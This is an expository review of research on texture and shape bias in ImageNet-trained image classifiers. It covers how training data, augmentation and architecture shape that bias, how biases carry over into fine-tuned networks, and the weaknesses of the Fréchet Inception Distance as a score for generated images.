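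A feeder is good evidence for a hummingbird, but it should be weighed against the rest of the picture. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feeder makes a hummingbird 50 times as likely and the absence of any visible bird makes one 1,000 times less likely. Someone who used both facts would conclude that there was no hummingbird. ImageNet gives a network little chance to learn the second fact. Neuhaus and colleagues note that hummingbird feeders appear in the training set only in images labelled "hummingbird", so predicting "hummingbird" from the feeder alone always matched the training label.

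None of the 1,000 classes is correct for a photograph of an empty feeder, and the networks cannot output "none of these". A person who had to choose from the same list might also pick "hummingbird". This doesn't explain the errors on bees, for which the correct class was available.

Some cues have no legitimate use. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Zhiheng Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark of Chinese characters that runs across many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons. Adding a similar watermark to photographs of other things raised the score for "carton" in nearly every network tested, from ResNet-50 to large transformers. Unlike water around a duck, the watermark doesn't help identify cartons in photographs from other sources. Ordinary test accuracy is unlikely to expose the problem, because ImageNet's test photographs come from the same kinds of source as its training photographs.

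## How data, augmentation and architecture shape the reliance

The watermark on ImageNet's cartons happens to be there because of where the photographs came from, so a network trained on other photographs would not be expected to learn it. The preference for texture might also come from the training photographs, from the way they are cropped and distorted during training, or from the convolutional architecture. Researchers have changed one of these at a time, usually in a ResNet-50, and measured shape bias on the hybrid images again. Changes to the training images have made the largest difference.

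### Replacing textures with brushwork

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet networks prefer texture because texture is enough to get most ImageNet labels right, as results from BagNets had suggested. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the texture of a painting picked at random from a set of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline, but unrelated brush strokes replace its fur.

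The style transfer used for the hybrids would have taken far too long for a million images, so they used a faster method called AdaIN. One network turns the photograph and the painting into filter responses. AdaIN then shifts and rescales each filter's responses to the photograph, x, so that they have the same average μ and standard deviation σ as its responses to the painting, y:

new response = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

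A second network turns the result back into a picture. Using different methods for the training images and the hybrids also keeps the test results from depending on the quirks of one method.

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues also measured the top-5 accuracy of networks trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

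| Network | ImageNet → ImageNet | ImageNet → Stylized | Stylized → Stylized | Stylized → ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The arrows run from training images to test images. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs does poorly on stylized ones, but one trained on stylized images does well on ordinary photographs. The BagNet rows show that small patches are not enough to classify stylized images well. Going from the whole image to 9-pixel patches lowers accuracy by 23 points on ImageNet and 69 on Stylized-ImageNet. Some of the drop on Stylized-ImageNet may come from damage to local shape, because brush strokes also roughen small contours such as the edge of a beak.

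Geirhos and colleagues then used ResNet-50s as backbones for an object detector and tested it on Pascal VOC and MS COCO, two standard detection datasets. They measured performance by mean average precision.

| Training of the backbone | ImageNet top-1 | Pascal VOC | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7% | 52.3% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 70.6% | 51.9% |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0% | 53.8% |
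| Both, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76.72% | 75.1% | 55.2% |

They attribute the improvement to shape, since a detector has to draw a box around the whole object. The second row gives reason to doubt this, because the network with the 81% shape bias is no better for detection than the ordinary one. That network is also a much weaker classifier, so its use of shape may have made up for other weaknesses. But the gain appears only when training includes both kinds of image, and greater variety in the training images could explain it equally well. The last network also had an extra round of training.

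The network trained only on stylized images coped better than the ordinary one with noise, changes in contrast and every other distortion tested except blur.

### Cropping, blur and noise

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) asked whether changes to the training images that are more natural than random brush strokes would also raise shape bias.

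The first experiment compared random cropping, the standard method, with always cropping from the centre. Random cropping cuts a rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of each photograph and resizes it to the network's input size. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur and no outline, which makes shape a less reliable guide to the label.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Top-1 accuracy, random crops | Top-1 accuracy, centre crops |
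|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random cropping strengthened the texture bias of all four networks. It also made them 3 to 9 points more accurate, which helps explain why it is standard practice.

Hermann and colleagues next kept the random crops and distorted half of the training images. Random noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8%, and blur to 25.2%. Quarter-turn rotations had no effect (19.4%), and blanking out part of the image raised shape bias only slightly, to 21.4%. Noise and blur both hide fine detail, so they probably make fine textures less useful for predicting the label. The effects added up when they combined the changes. Each row below includes the changes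 in the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet top-1 | Sketches top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Add colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Add blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Add noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
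| Distort images more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Train for 270 passes instead of 90 | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the rise didn't come only from a loss of texture answers. Still, 38% of the final network's answers matched neither cue.

Hermann and colleagues note that the shape-biased networks also did better on sketches, which contain little texture. Most of that gain came from colour distortion alone, when shape bias was still only 26%. The last three changes raised shape bias from 36% to 62%, but they improved accuracy on sketches by less than a point and lowered it on ordinary photographs by nearly five. A higher shape bias therefore isn't a reliable sign that a network will recognise more sketches.

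In a smaller experiment with 16 classes, a higher learning rate (larger adjustments to the weights at each step) also gave a higher shape bias. Hermann and colleagues suggest that larger steps make training more random, with an effect similar to adding noise to the images.

### Training without labels

ImageNet's labels could cause the reliance on texture, since telling apart its many dog breeds requires attention to coats. To test this, Hermann and colleagues took ResNet-50s trained without labels, froze their convolutional layers, and trained only a final classifier on ImageNet.

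| Training of the convolutional layers | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the label | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Predict how far the image has been turned | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% | 44.4% |
| Match altered copies of an image (Exemplar) | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% | 41.8% |
| Match altered copies of an image (SimCLR) | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
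| Predict the label, with SimCLR's distortions | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 76.3% |

All of these networks still chose texture more often than shape, so labels can't be the only cause of this preference. The rotation task raised the shape bias score by ten points because the network recognised fewer textures, while the share of shape answers hardly changed.

SimCLR's higher shape bias seems to come from its distortions (random crops, colour distortion and blur). A network trained with labels and the same distortions had an even higher shape bias. It was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, so a higher shape bias doesn't always reduce accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks in 2021 and likewise found that SimCLR's unusual robustness to noise and low contrast came from its distortions, and that training without labels made little difference.

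### Shape information that the classifier leaves unused

A network that classifies images by texture may still encode much information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted linear classifiers to the activations in their late layers. One classifier identified the shape in each hybrid image and another identified the texture, with a chance accuracy of 6.25%.

The classifiers got the shape right for 77.9% of images and the texture for 65.6% when they used AlexNet's last convolutional layers. When they used ResNet-50's final 7×7 grid, they got 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture, although this ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only 26%. The network therefore still has much of the information about shape just before it produces its answer, but makes little use of it.

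Linear classifiers identified shape less accurately after ResNet-50 averaged its features over the 49 spatial positions. This fits the idea that pooling discards the arrangement of parts, but pooling also reduces about 100,000 numbers to 2,048, which could make almost any property harder to recover. The classifiers may also have used local contours to identify shape, so their results don't show that the networks represent whole outlines.

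### Why an easy cue can beat a better one

A network doesn't necessarily learn to use every cue that would help. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with artificial data in which they controlled how well each cue predicted the label.

In one experiment, each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits contained an easy cue, which a network can extract with a single weighted sum. The other 16 contained a hard cue, which depends on a combination of digits that no weighted sum can capture. When the hard cue matched the label 90% of the time and the easy cue only 80%, a small network still relied more on the easy cue.

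Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When two cues each predicted the class perfectly, the networks represented colour much more strongly than shape, and shape much more strongly than texture. The order was the same before training, when Hermann and Lampinen measured how well a linear classifier could read each cue from a network with random weights. In AlexNet, training sometimes left the weaker cue harder to read than it had been at the start, even though that cue predicted the class perfectly.

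This explains how a network can neglect a useful cue, but it doesn't directly explain texture bias on ImageNet, because networks relied more on shape than texture in these pictures. In Kayyam's experiment with striped and dotted shapes, they relied more on texture. Which cue is easier evidently depends on the images. Texture may be the easier cue in real photographs, because an animal's outline changes with its pose and the camera angle while its fur looks much the same, though neither experiment tested this.

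### How much the architecture contributes

Kayyam plausibly argues that small filters and pooling cause texture bias. A network can detect fur from a few pixels, but detecting a cat's outline requires many layers to combine distant contours correctly, so training may find a solution based on fur first.

Some of Hermann and colleagues' results fit this argument. They trained networks from scratch on large letters made of small copies of another letter, with either the large or the small letter as the label. BagNet-17, which can't combine distant patches, learned the small letters better, but AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones. An ordinary convolutional network can therefore learn global shape without special difficulty when the labels require it.

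ResNet-50's shape bias ranged from about 20% to 81% with different training images and the same architecture, which is the stronger evidence against a purely architectural explanation. Under the same random-crop recipe, the shape biases of the four architectures in the cropping experiment differed by only 17 points. Hermann and colleagues also tested three CORnets, networks modelled on the primate visual system, and found shape biases of 15%, 20% and 37%.

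Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with attention, which weights neighbouring positions according to their content, lowered its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. This suggests that convolution isn't the cause of the low shape bias. The result is weaker evidence about the role of locality, because each attention layer still covered only a 7×7 neighbourhood. Vision transformers, whose layers can connect any two parts of an image, had a higher shape bias than most standard convolutional networks in Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 comparison. Architecture therefore seems to have some influence, but less than the training images.

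The main experiments on shape bias give no figure for the standard EfficientNets, B0 to B7. The closest model in the 2021 comparison is Noisy Student, a very large EfficientNet trained on 300 million additional images, but the text gives no shape-bias figure for it either. ResNet-50's results vary too much with training to be a good substitute. Burgert and colleagues included EfficientNet-B5 in their suppression tests, but those measure reliance on cues, which could differ from a network's preference when cues conflict.

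### Comparing mistakes image by image

Two observers can have the same shape bias and still disagree about most individual images. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a stricter comparison called error consistency, which measures whether two observers get the same images wrong.

Two accurate observers will agree on many images by chance, because both are usually right. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is

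c_expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_observed − c_expected) / (1 − c_expected)

Suppose two observers each classify 80% of images correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they actually agree in this way on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means that they fail on the same images. A high κ doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way, because different strategies can fail on the same images.

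On the hybrids, where only the shape counts as correct, κ averaged 0.331 between two people, but was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50 and 0.080 between people and AlexNet. CORnet-S, the most elaborate of the CORnets, scored only 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its brain-inspired design evidently did little to make its mistakes more like people's.

Researchers can also use error consistency to compare the influence of data and architecture. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a different architecture trained on the same photographs, and with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

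| Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50 | Hybrids | Stylized images | Edge drawings | Sketches | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Changing the training images altered the pattern of mistakes far more than changing the architecture did, except on silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. However, the comparison somewhat favours finding a larger effect from data, because Stylized-ImageNet is an extreme change of data and VGG-16 is still a convolutional network.

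A network's shape bias can increase without its mistakes becoming more human-like. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that fine-tuning a ResNet on distorted images raised its shape bias but lowered its error consistency with people. A transformer's shape bias also rose, but its error consistency did not change significantly.

### More images and captions

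ImageNet's 1.28 million training images are few by later standards. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image, including sketches, hybrids, noise and blur. In a selection of these networks, training on more data improved accuracy much more consistently than it made their mistakes more like people's.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
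|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M version | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL version | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP, a transformer | 400 million, with captions | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student, an EfficientNet | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Averaged over all the kinds of image tested, Noisy Student was more accurate than people, but its mistakes were less like theirs than an ordinary ResNet-50's were. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, hybrids and blurred images, more accurate networks also made more human-like mistakes, and larger training sets improved both accuracy and the resemblance to human mistakes. Texture is missing or misleading in most of these images. On the other 12 kinds, including noise and altered colours, more accurate networks did not make more human-like mistakes.

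CLIP's mistakes were the most human-like of all, and Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain it, because Noisy Student had almost as much. Better labels don't seem to either, since a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels supplied by CLIP behaved much like an ordinary one. A ResNet-50 trained with captions, as CLIP was, did poorly on altered images, so captions apparently help only with a suitable architecture.

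Later models that pair images with language have reached human levels of shape bias. The 2023 paper *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* tested text-to-image generators, which can classify a picture by checking which class name best accounts for it. The paper reports shape biases of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, compared with an average of 96% for people.

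The shape bias of Imagen and Stable Diffusion may come from the noise used in their training rather than from their ability to generate images. Both learn by removing noise from images, and the same paper reports that adding this kind of noise to both the training and test images raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 78%. The noise may have raised the score partly by hiding textures in the test images.

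Chatbots that accept images usually pass them through a separate vision network first. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that these chatbots make similar mistakes on the hybrids, and that their mistakes partly resemble those of their vision networks. The vision network therefore still influences the answers after a language model is added.

### Accurate networks and the primate brain

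Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that more accurate networks are now worse models of biological vision, although higher accuracy once seemed to make them better ones.

One of their comparisons uses recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the object-recognition pathway in monkeys. For each network, researchers fit a weighted sum of its units' responses to the neurons' activity, then test the prediction on new images. Among the best networks, predictions improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' activity. Above that level, predictions got worse as accuracy rose. ResNet-50 with PyTorch's older weights (76.13%) and EfficientNet-B0 (77.1%) are both above it. A second set of recordings showed a similar reversal. There, EVA-02,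 a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy on ImageNet, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of ImageNet photographs that help identify the object. They compared these marks with maps of the pixels that most affect each network's answer. Agreement peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet and fell sharply among more accurate networks, which the researchers say use features such as background textures. This peak is harder to interpret than the neural results, because adversarial training tends to produce clearer pixel maps, which could account for some of the agreement even if the network's strategy is no more human-like.

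These comparisons don't measure shape bias, so they don't contradict the high scores of the text-to-image models. A network could choose shape on every hybrid and still predict neurons poorly. Higher accuracy also doesn't have to bring the decline. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to classify ImageNet while also matching the regions people had marked, the networks predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better.

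## What carries over when a pretrained network is reused

Most of the experiments so far tested networks on ImageNet's own classes or on similar ones. Someone who downloads a ResNet-50 to classify skin lesions discards its final layer and may retrain everything else, so the network's reliance on fur or bird feeders may not carry over. That depends mainly on how many weights change and whether relying on the old cues causes errors on the new training images.

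### Frozen features, fine-tuning and measurement

Reusing a network takes the least computation when its weights are frozen and only a new final layer is trained. A frozen ResNet-50 still turns each image into the same 2,048 numbers, and training changes only how much weight the new layer gives each one. If one of these numbers responds both to fences and to something useful, the new layer may be unable to use the useful part without also responding to fences.

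Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and lets training change all of them. It takes more computation but often gives higher accuracy. In principle, it could remove anything the network learned before.

Researchers can also use a pretrained network to measure images without further training. They run each image through the network and use the numbers just before the final layer as a description of that image. Image generators are scored this way, and the scores leave out any image property that the network doesn't detect.

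### Why new training images may leave an old cue in place

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) use a linear classifier to explain how a cue could survive fine-tuning. With x for the pixel values, w for their weights, y for the label (0 or 1) and σ for the function that turns a score into a probability, each training image contributes the gradient

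(σ(w · x) − y) · x

Each training step changes a weight by a multiple of its pixel's value. Suppose pretraining left a weight of 5 on a corner pixel, and that corner is black (0) in every new training image. The weight stays at 5 however long training lasts, and a bright corner in a later image still raises the score.

In real networks, however, many training recipes shrink all the weights slightly at every step, which would slowly shrink the 5 toward zero. In a deep network, the same weights also help to detect many different patterns, so learning a new task may disturb an old cue by accident.

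Salman and colleagues tested whether a cue learned in pretraining carries over, using a ResNet-18. They added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and left the labels unchanged, which made the square a cue for dogs. They then adapted the network to other datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and collections of bird, car and food images, with no squares in the training images. Finally, they added the square to test images that the network had classified correctly and measured the share it now got wrong. A square can also cause errors by covering part of the object, so they compared the results with those of a network pretrained on the unaltered ImageNet.

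| New training images | Only the final layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|
| No squares | The square still causes extra errors | It still causes extra errors, but fewer |
| Squares spread evenly over all classes | Some of the effect remains | The effect disappears |

Adding the square to more dog photographs made the original network more sensitive to it, but made no consistent difference to the adapted networks. The cue carried over even when only a small share of the photographs were marked. A test of how strongly a published network relies on a cue may therefore be a poor guide to how strongly networks adapted from it will.

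The result for frozen networks holds across more architectures than the result for full fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with several other architectures, using CIFAR-10 as the new task. The square carried over in all of them when the network was frozen, but under full fine-tuning it seemed to carry over less in every other architecture than in ResNet-18.

### People, fences and tennis balls

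Ordinary datasets don't contain yellow squares, so Salman and colleagues also tried natural cues. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats, using photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but not the cats. They then trained it further on 485 new photographs of each animal, none with people in them. The network remained highly sensitive to people, whether they froze its features or fine-tuned all of it.

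Another test started with a network trained to classify faces as old or young. Its training set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men, so the network came to associate men with old age. It was then retrained on 10,000 faces, with equal numbers in all four groups. Even when all the layers were retrained, it was still more sensitive to gender than a network pretrained on balanced data.

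This result is more worrying than the one for the yellow square, because balanced data and full fine-tuning did remove the network's reliance on the square. The results may differ because the task stayed the same here. A network that already classifies most faces correctly makes few errors for further training to correct.

Salman and colleagues had deliberately exaggerated both biases. To see whether ordinary ImageNet pretraining has similar effects, they looked for patterns that were easy to paste onto any image. A chain-like mesh made an ImageNet network more likely to predict "chainlink fence", and a yellow disc made it more likely to predict "tennis ball". They then adapted the network to CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and pasted the patterns onto the test images.

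With the mesh in place, the adapted networks predicted a few classes far more often than the rest, whether or not Salman and colleagues had frozen their pretrained weights. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread their predictions almost evenly over the ten classes. The disc and a pasted hat had the same effect. The mesh also skewed predictions on images of birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the disc did so on aircraft, birds and scenes.

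This is good evidence that ImageNet pretraining leaves a network sensitive to things that aren't part of the new task. It is weaker evidence about how much harm that does. An even spread of answers doesn't prove that the networks trained from scratch were still right, because a network could use every class equally often and still misclassify many images.

### Correcting an inherited bias with better data

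Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained a ResNet-50 to label faces as men or women, which gave it features closely tied to gender. Three control networks learned to detect hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 images to detect 11 other attributes, such as earrings, and measured bias as

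false positive rate for women − false positive rate for men

The gender network ended up no more biased than the controls on seven of the attributes, but more biased on the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Inherited bias was more likely to persist when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the new images, when it was harder to learn than gender, and when there were few new images. The gender network and a control became equally biased at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

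Wang and Russakovsky then tried to reduce bias by changing the new training images. In one task, women made up only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, in both the training and the test images. They raised this share only in the training images, by collecting different images or by giving more weight to some existing ones. The results below are for MoCo, a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels. AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random face with the attribute than to a random face without it.

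| Women's share of positive training images | AUC, new images | Bias, new images | AUC, reweighted images | Bias, reweighted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A modest change to the data therefore removed much of the bias with little loss of accuracy. But the experiment doesn't separate inherited bias from new bias. Men made up 80% of the positive examples in the original training images, so the network may have learned part of the −0.46 bias during fine-tuning.

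Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. Freezing can't be the whole explanation, because the network that judged age kept some of its bias after full fine-tuning on balanced faces.

Pretraining can also leave a network worse at recognizing objects that look different in countries ImageNet hardly covers. Wang and Russakovsky compared a network pretrained on ImageNet with one pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically diverse collection. They fine-tuned both on 128 images and tested them on 15 kinds of household object from around the world. When 10% of the fine-tuning images came from the same collection as the test images, the ImageNet network had a top-5 accuracy of 8.4% and the GeoDE network 13.1%. Raising that share to 20% increased the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%.

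The direction of this result is plausible, but the accuracies are strangely low. Five random guesses among 15 objects would include the right one a third of the time, so either the networks had more than 15 objects to choose from or they did worse than chance.

### Backbones trained on adversarial examples

More accurate ImageNet networks usually make better backbones. But in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) report that adversarial training can make a network more useful for other tasks even though it lowers ImageNet accuracy.

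The researchers trained ResNets with different limits ε on the total change to each image. A change of ε = 3, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, alters each colour value by about 0.8% of the brightness range. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was 75.8% with standard training, 73.2% with ε = 0.5 and 62.8% with ε = 3. The researchers then froze the networks and trained new final layers on other image datasets. For the last two columns, they shrank every image to 32×32 pixels and enlarged it again before feeding it to the network.

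| New task, frozen ResNet-50 | Standard | ε = 0.5 | ε = 3 | Standard, shrunken images | ε = 3, shrunken images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 91.1% | 94.8% | 79.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 74.2% | 79.4% | 58.0% | 79.5% |
| Types of aircraft | 37.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 28.6% |
| Dishes of food | 65.5% | 64.2% | 58.9% | 36.5% | 46.5% |
| Breeds of cat and dog | 90.9% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 54.0% | 69.4% |
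| Textures | 68.1% | 65.2% | 59.6% | 41.3% | 43.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the network adversarially trained with ε = 3 beat the standard one by 15 points, although it was 13 points worse on ImageNet. It did worse than the standard network on food, pets and textures at full resolution. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best ε depends on how fine the relevant details are. CIFAR images are so small that they lack fine detail even when enlarged. When the researchers removed fine detail from the other datasets too, strong adversarial training helped on all of them.

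Their broader explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore signals that people also ignore, so its features are closer to the ones people use. They call the question open. The results with shrunken images also fit a narrower explanation, that a standard network's features depend on fine patterns and work poorly without them.

Adversarial training looks more widely useful in the headline comparison than in this table. The comparison takes the best network of each kind for each of 12 collections, and with frozen features the adversarially trained network has the higher average on all 12. For several collections, that network appears to have been an extra-wide ResNet-50 trained with ε = 0.01, a limit so small that the training images hardly changed. It reached 69.3% on food, compared with 65.0% for the standard wide network. At normal width, the same setting made almost no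 difference (65.4% and 65.5%), so something other than robustness may explain the gap between the two wide networks.

Full fine-tuning shrinks the advantage of adversarially trained networks over standard ones. The best adversarially trained networks reached 98.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 89.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.7% and 86.2% for the best standard networks. On the other ten datasets, their advantage was at most 1.4 points.

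Adversarially trained backbones also improved object detection, as did the backbones Geirhos and colleagues trained on Stylized-ImageNet combined with ordinary photographs. Adversarial training did better than training on stylized images on every classification task where Salman and colleagues compared the two. A high shape bias therefore can't be the only thing that makes a backbone transfer well.

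### Tasks where texture or colour is the right cue

Ignoring fine patterns hurts performance on tasks where the surface defines the class, as the drop on textures in the table above shows. Burgert and colleagues studied this by suppressing shape, texture and colour in photographs, medical images and satellite images, using the same alterations they had used to compare networks with people.

They used a ResNet-50 with a basic training recipe throughout. For the main results on natural photographs, they pretrained it on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on collections such as flowers and pets. For the medical and satellite images, they trained it from scratch. The tasks differ in their number of classes, so they rescaled accuracy to make guessing count as 0 and the result on unaltered images as 1:

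rescaled accuracy = (accuracy with cue suppressed − chance) ÷ (accuracy on originals − chance)

| Images | Training in the main comparison | Cue that stood out | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | Local shape | Small losses without texture or colour |
| Medical images | From scratch | Colour, in most collections | Texture mattered for tissue and blood cells, but little for retinas and skin |
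| Satellite and aerial images | From scratch | Texture | Colour also mattered, and local shape less than in photographs |

These differences make sense. Doctors use colour to judge skin lesions and stained tissue, so a network that relies on colour may be using the right evidence. Chest X-rays, which have no colour, were the exception. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning from research on skin lesions that pushing a network towards shape may be counterproductive in medicine. In aerial images, a field or a residential area can have almost any outline, but it has a characteristic pattern.

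The different training methods complicate the comparison, but they probably don't explain the difference in results, because networks trained from scratch on natural photographs relied on local shape even more than the pretrained ones did. But the main medical and satellite networks were not trained on ImageNet, so their results show which cues are useful for those tasks, not which cues an ImageNet backbone would carry over.

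The finding that colour matters little in natural photographs conflicts with a result from Singh and colleagues. On much the same flower collection, their fine-tuned ResNet-18 lost a third of its accuracy when the images were in greyscale. The two groups used networks of different depths and different training recipes, but it isn't clear that either difference could explain so large a gap. Anyone fine-tuning a network for a task like this can't safely assume that colour is unimportant.

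### Scoring generated images with an ImageNet network

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a widely used score for programs that generate images. It relies on Inception v3, the network from Carter and colleagues' pixel-deletion experiments. The procedure is:

1. Take a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones, typically 50,000 each.
2. Run both sets through an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, and keep the 2,048 numbers that it computes for each image just before the class scores.
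3. For each set, calculate the average of every number (μ) and a table of how the numbers vary together (the covariance, Σ).
4. Treat each set as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and calculate the distance between the two.

With t for the real images and g for the generated ones, *Generative AI in Vision* (2024) gives the formula as

FID = |μ_t − μ_g|² + tr(Σ_t + Σ_g − 2√(Σ_t Σ_g))

where tr adds up the entries on the diagonal of the table. A lower score is better. If the network produced only one number per image, with standard deviation s, the formula would reduce to (μ_t − μ_g)² + (s_t − s_g)². Real images with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and generated ones with 0.4 and 0.1, would then have a distance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

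FID therefore compares two sets of images only by the features Inception v3 extracts from them. The network learned those features by training to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which did not require it to detect whether a face has matching eyes.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports that matching the mix of ImageNet classes the network detects in generated images to the mix in real ones lowers FID, even though the images get no better. This is plausible because each class score is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 numbers that FID compares, so sets of images with similar class scores will tend to have similar numbers too. A portrait generator could therefore improve its FID by matching how often hats and ties appear in the real images.

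### When people and the score disagree

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of FID against human judgement in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers about whether single images were real or generated. A model counted as more realistic if people made more mistakes about its images.

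Except on CIFAR-10, neither FID nor any other common score based on Inception v3 correlated strongly with people's judgements. Diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, produced the images people most often mistook for real ones on every dataset except faces, where they did about as well as the other models. Yet FID often ranked them below generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

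FID also rewards variety, which people can't judge from single images, so the GANs might have deserved their better scores. Stein and colleagues checked this by measuring the variety of images within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN, one of the GANs, produced less varied images than most of the diffusion models but still had a better FID. They also found that people weren't mistaking unusual real photographs for fakes.

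"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" examines FID, a score that rates generated images by comparing their Inception v3 features with those of real images. The paper uses heatmaps to show which regions of an image most affect the score. In portraits, these regions were mostly outside the face, and in bedrooms, the score depended mainly on a single object. The regions corresponded to the ImageNet class that Inception v3 rated most likely, which agrees with the argument that FID depends partly on the mix of ImageNet classes in the images.

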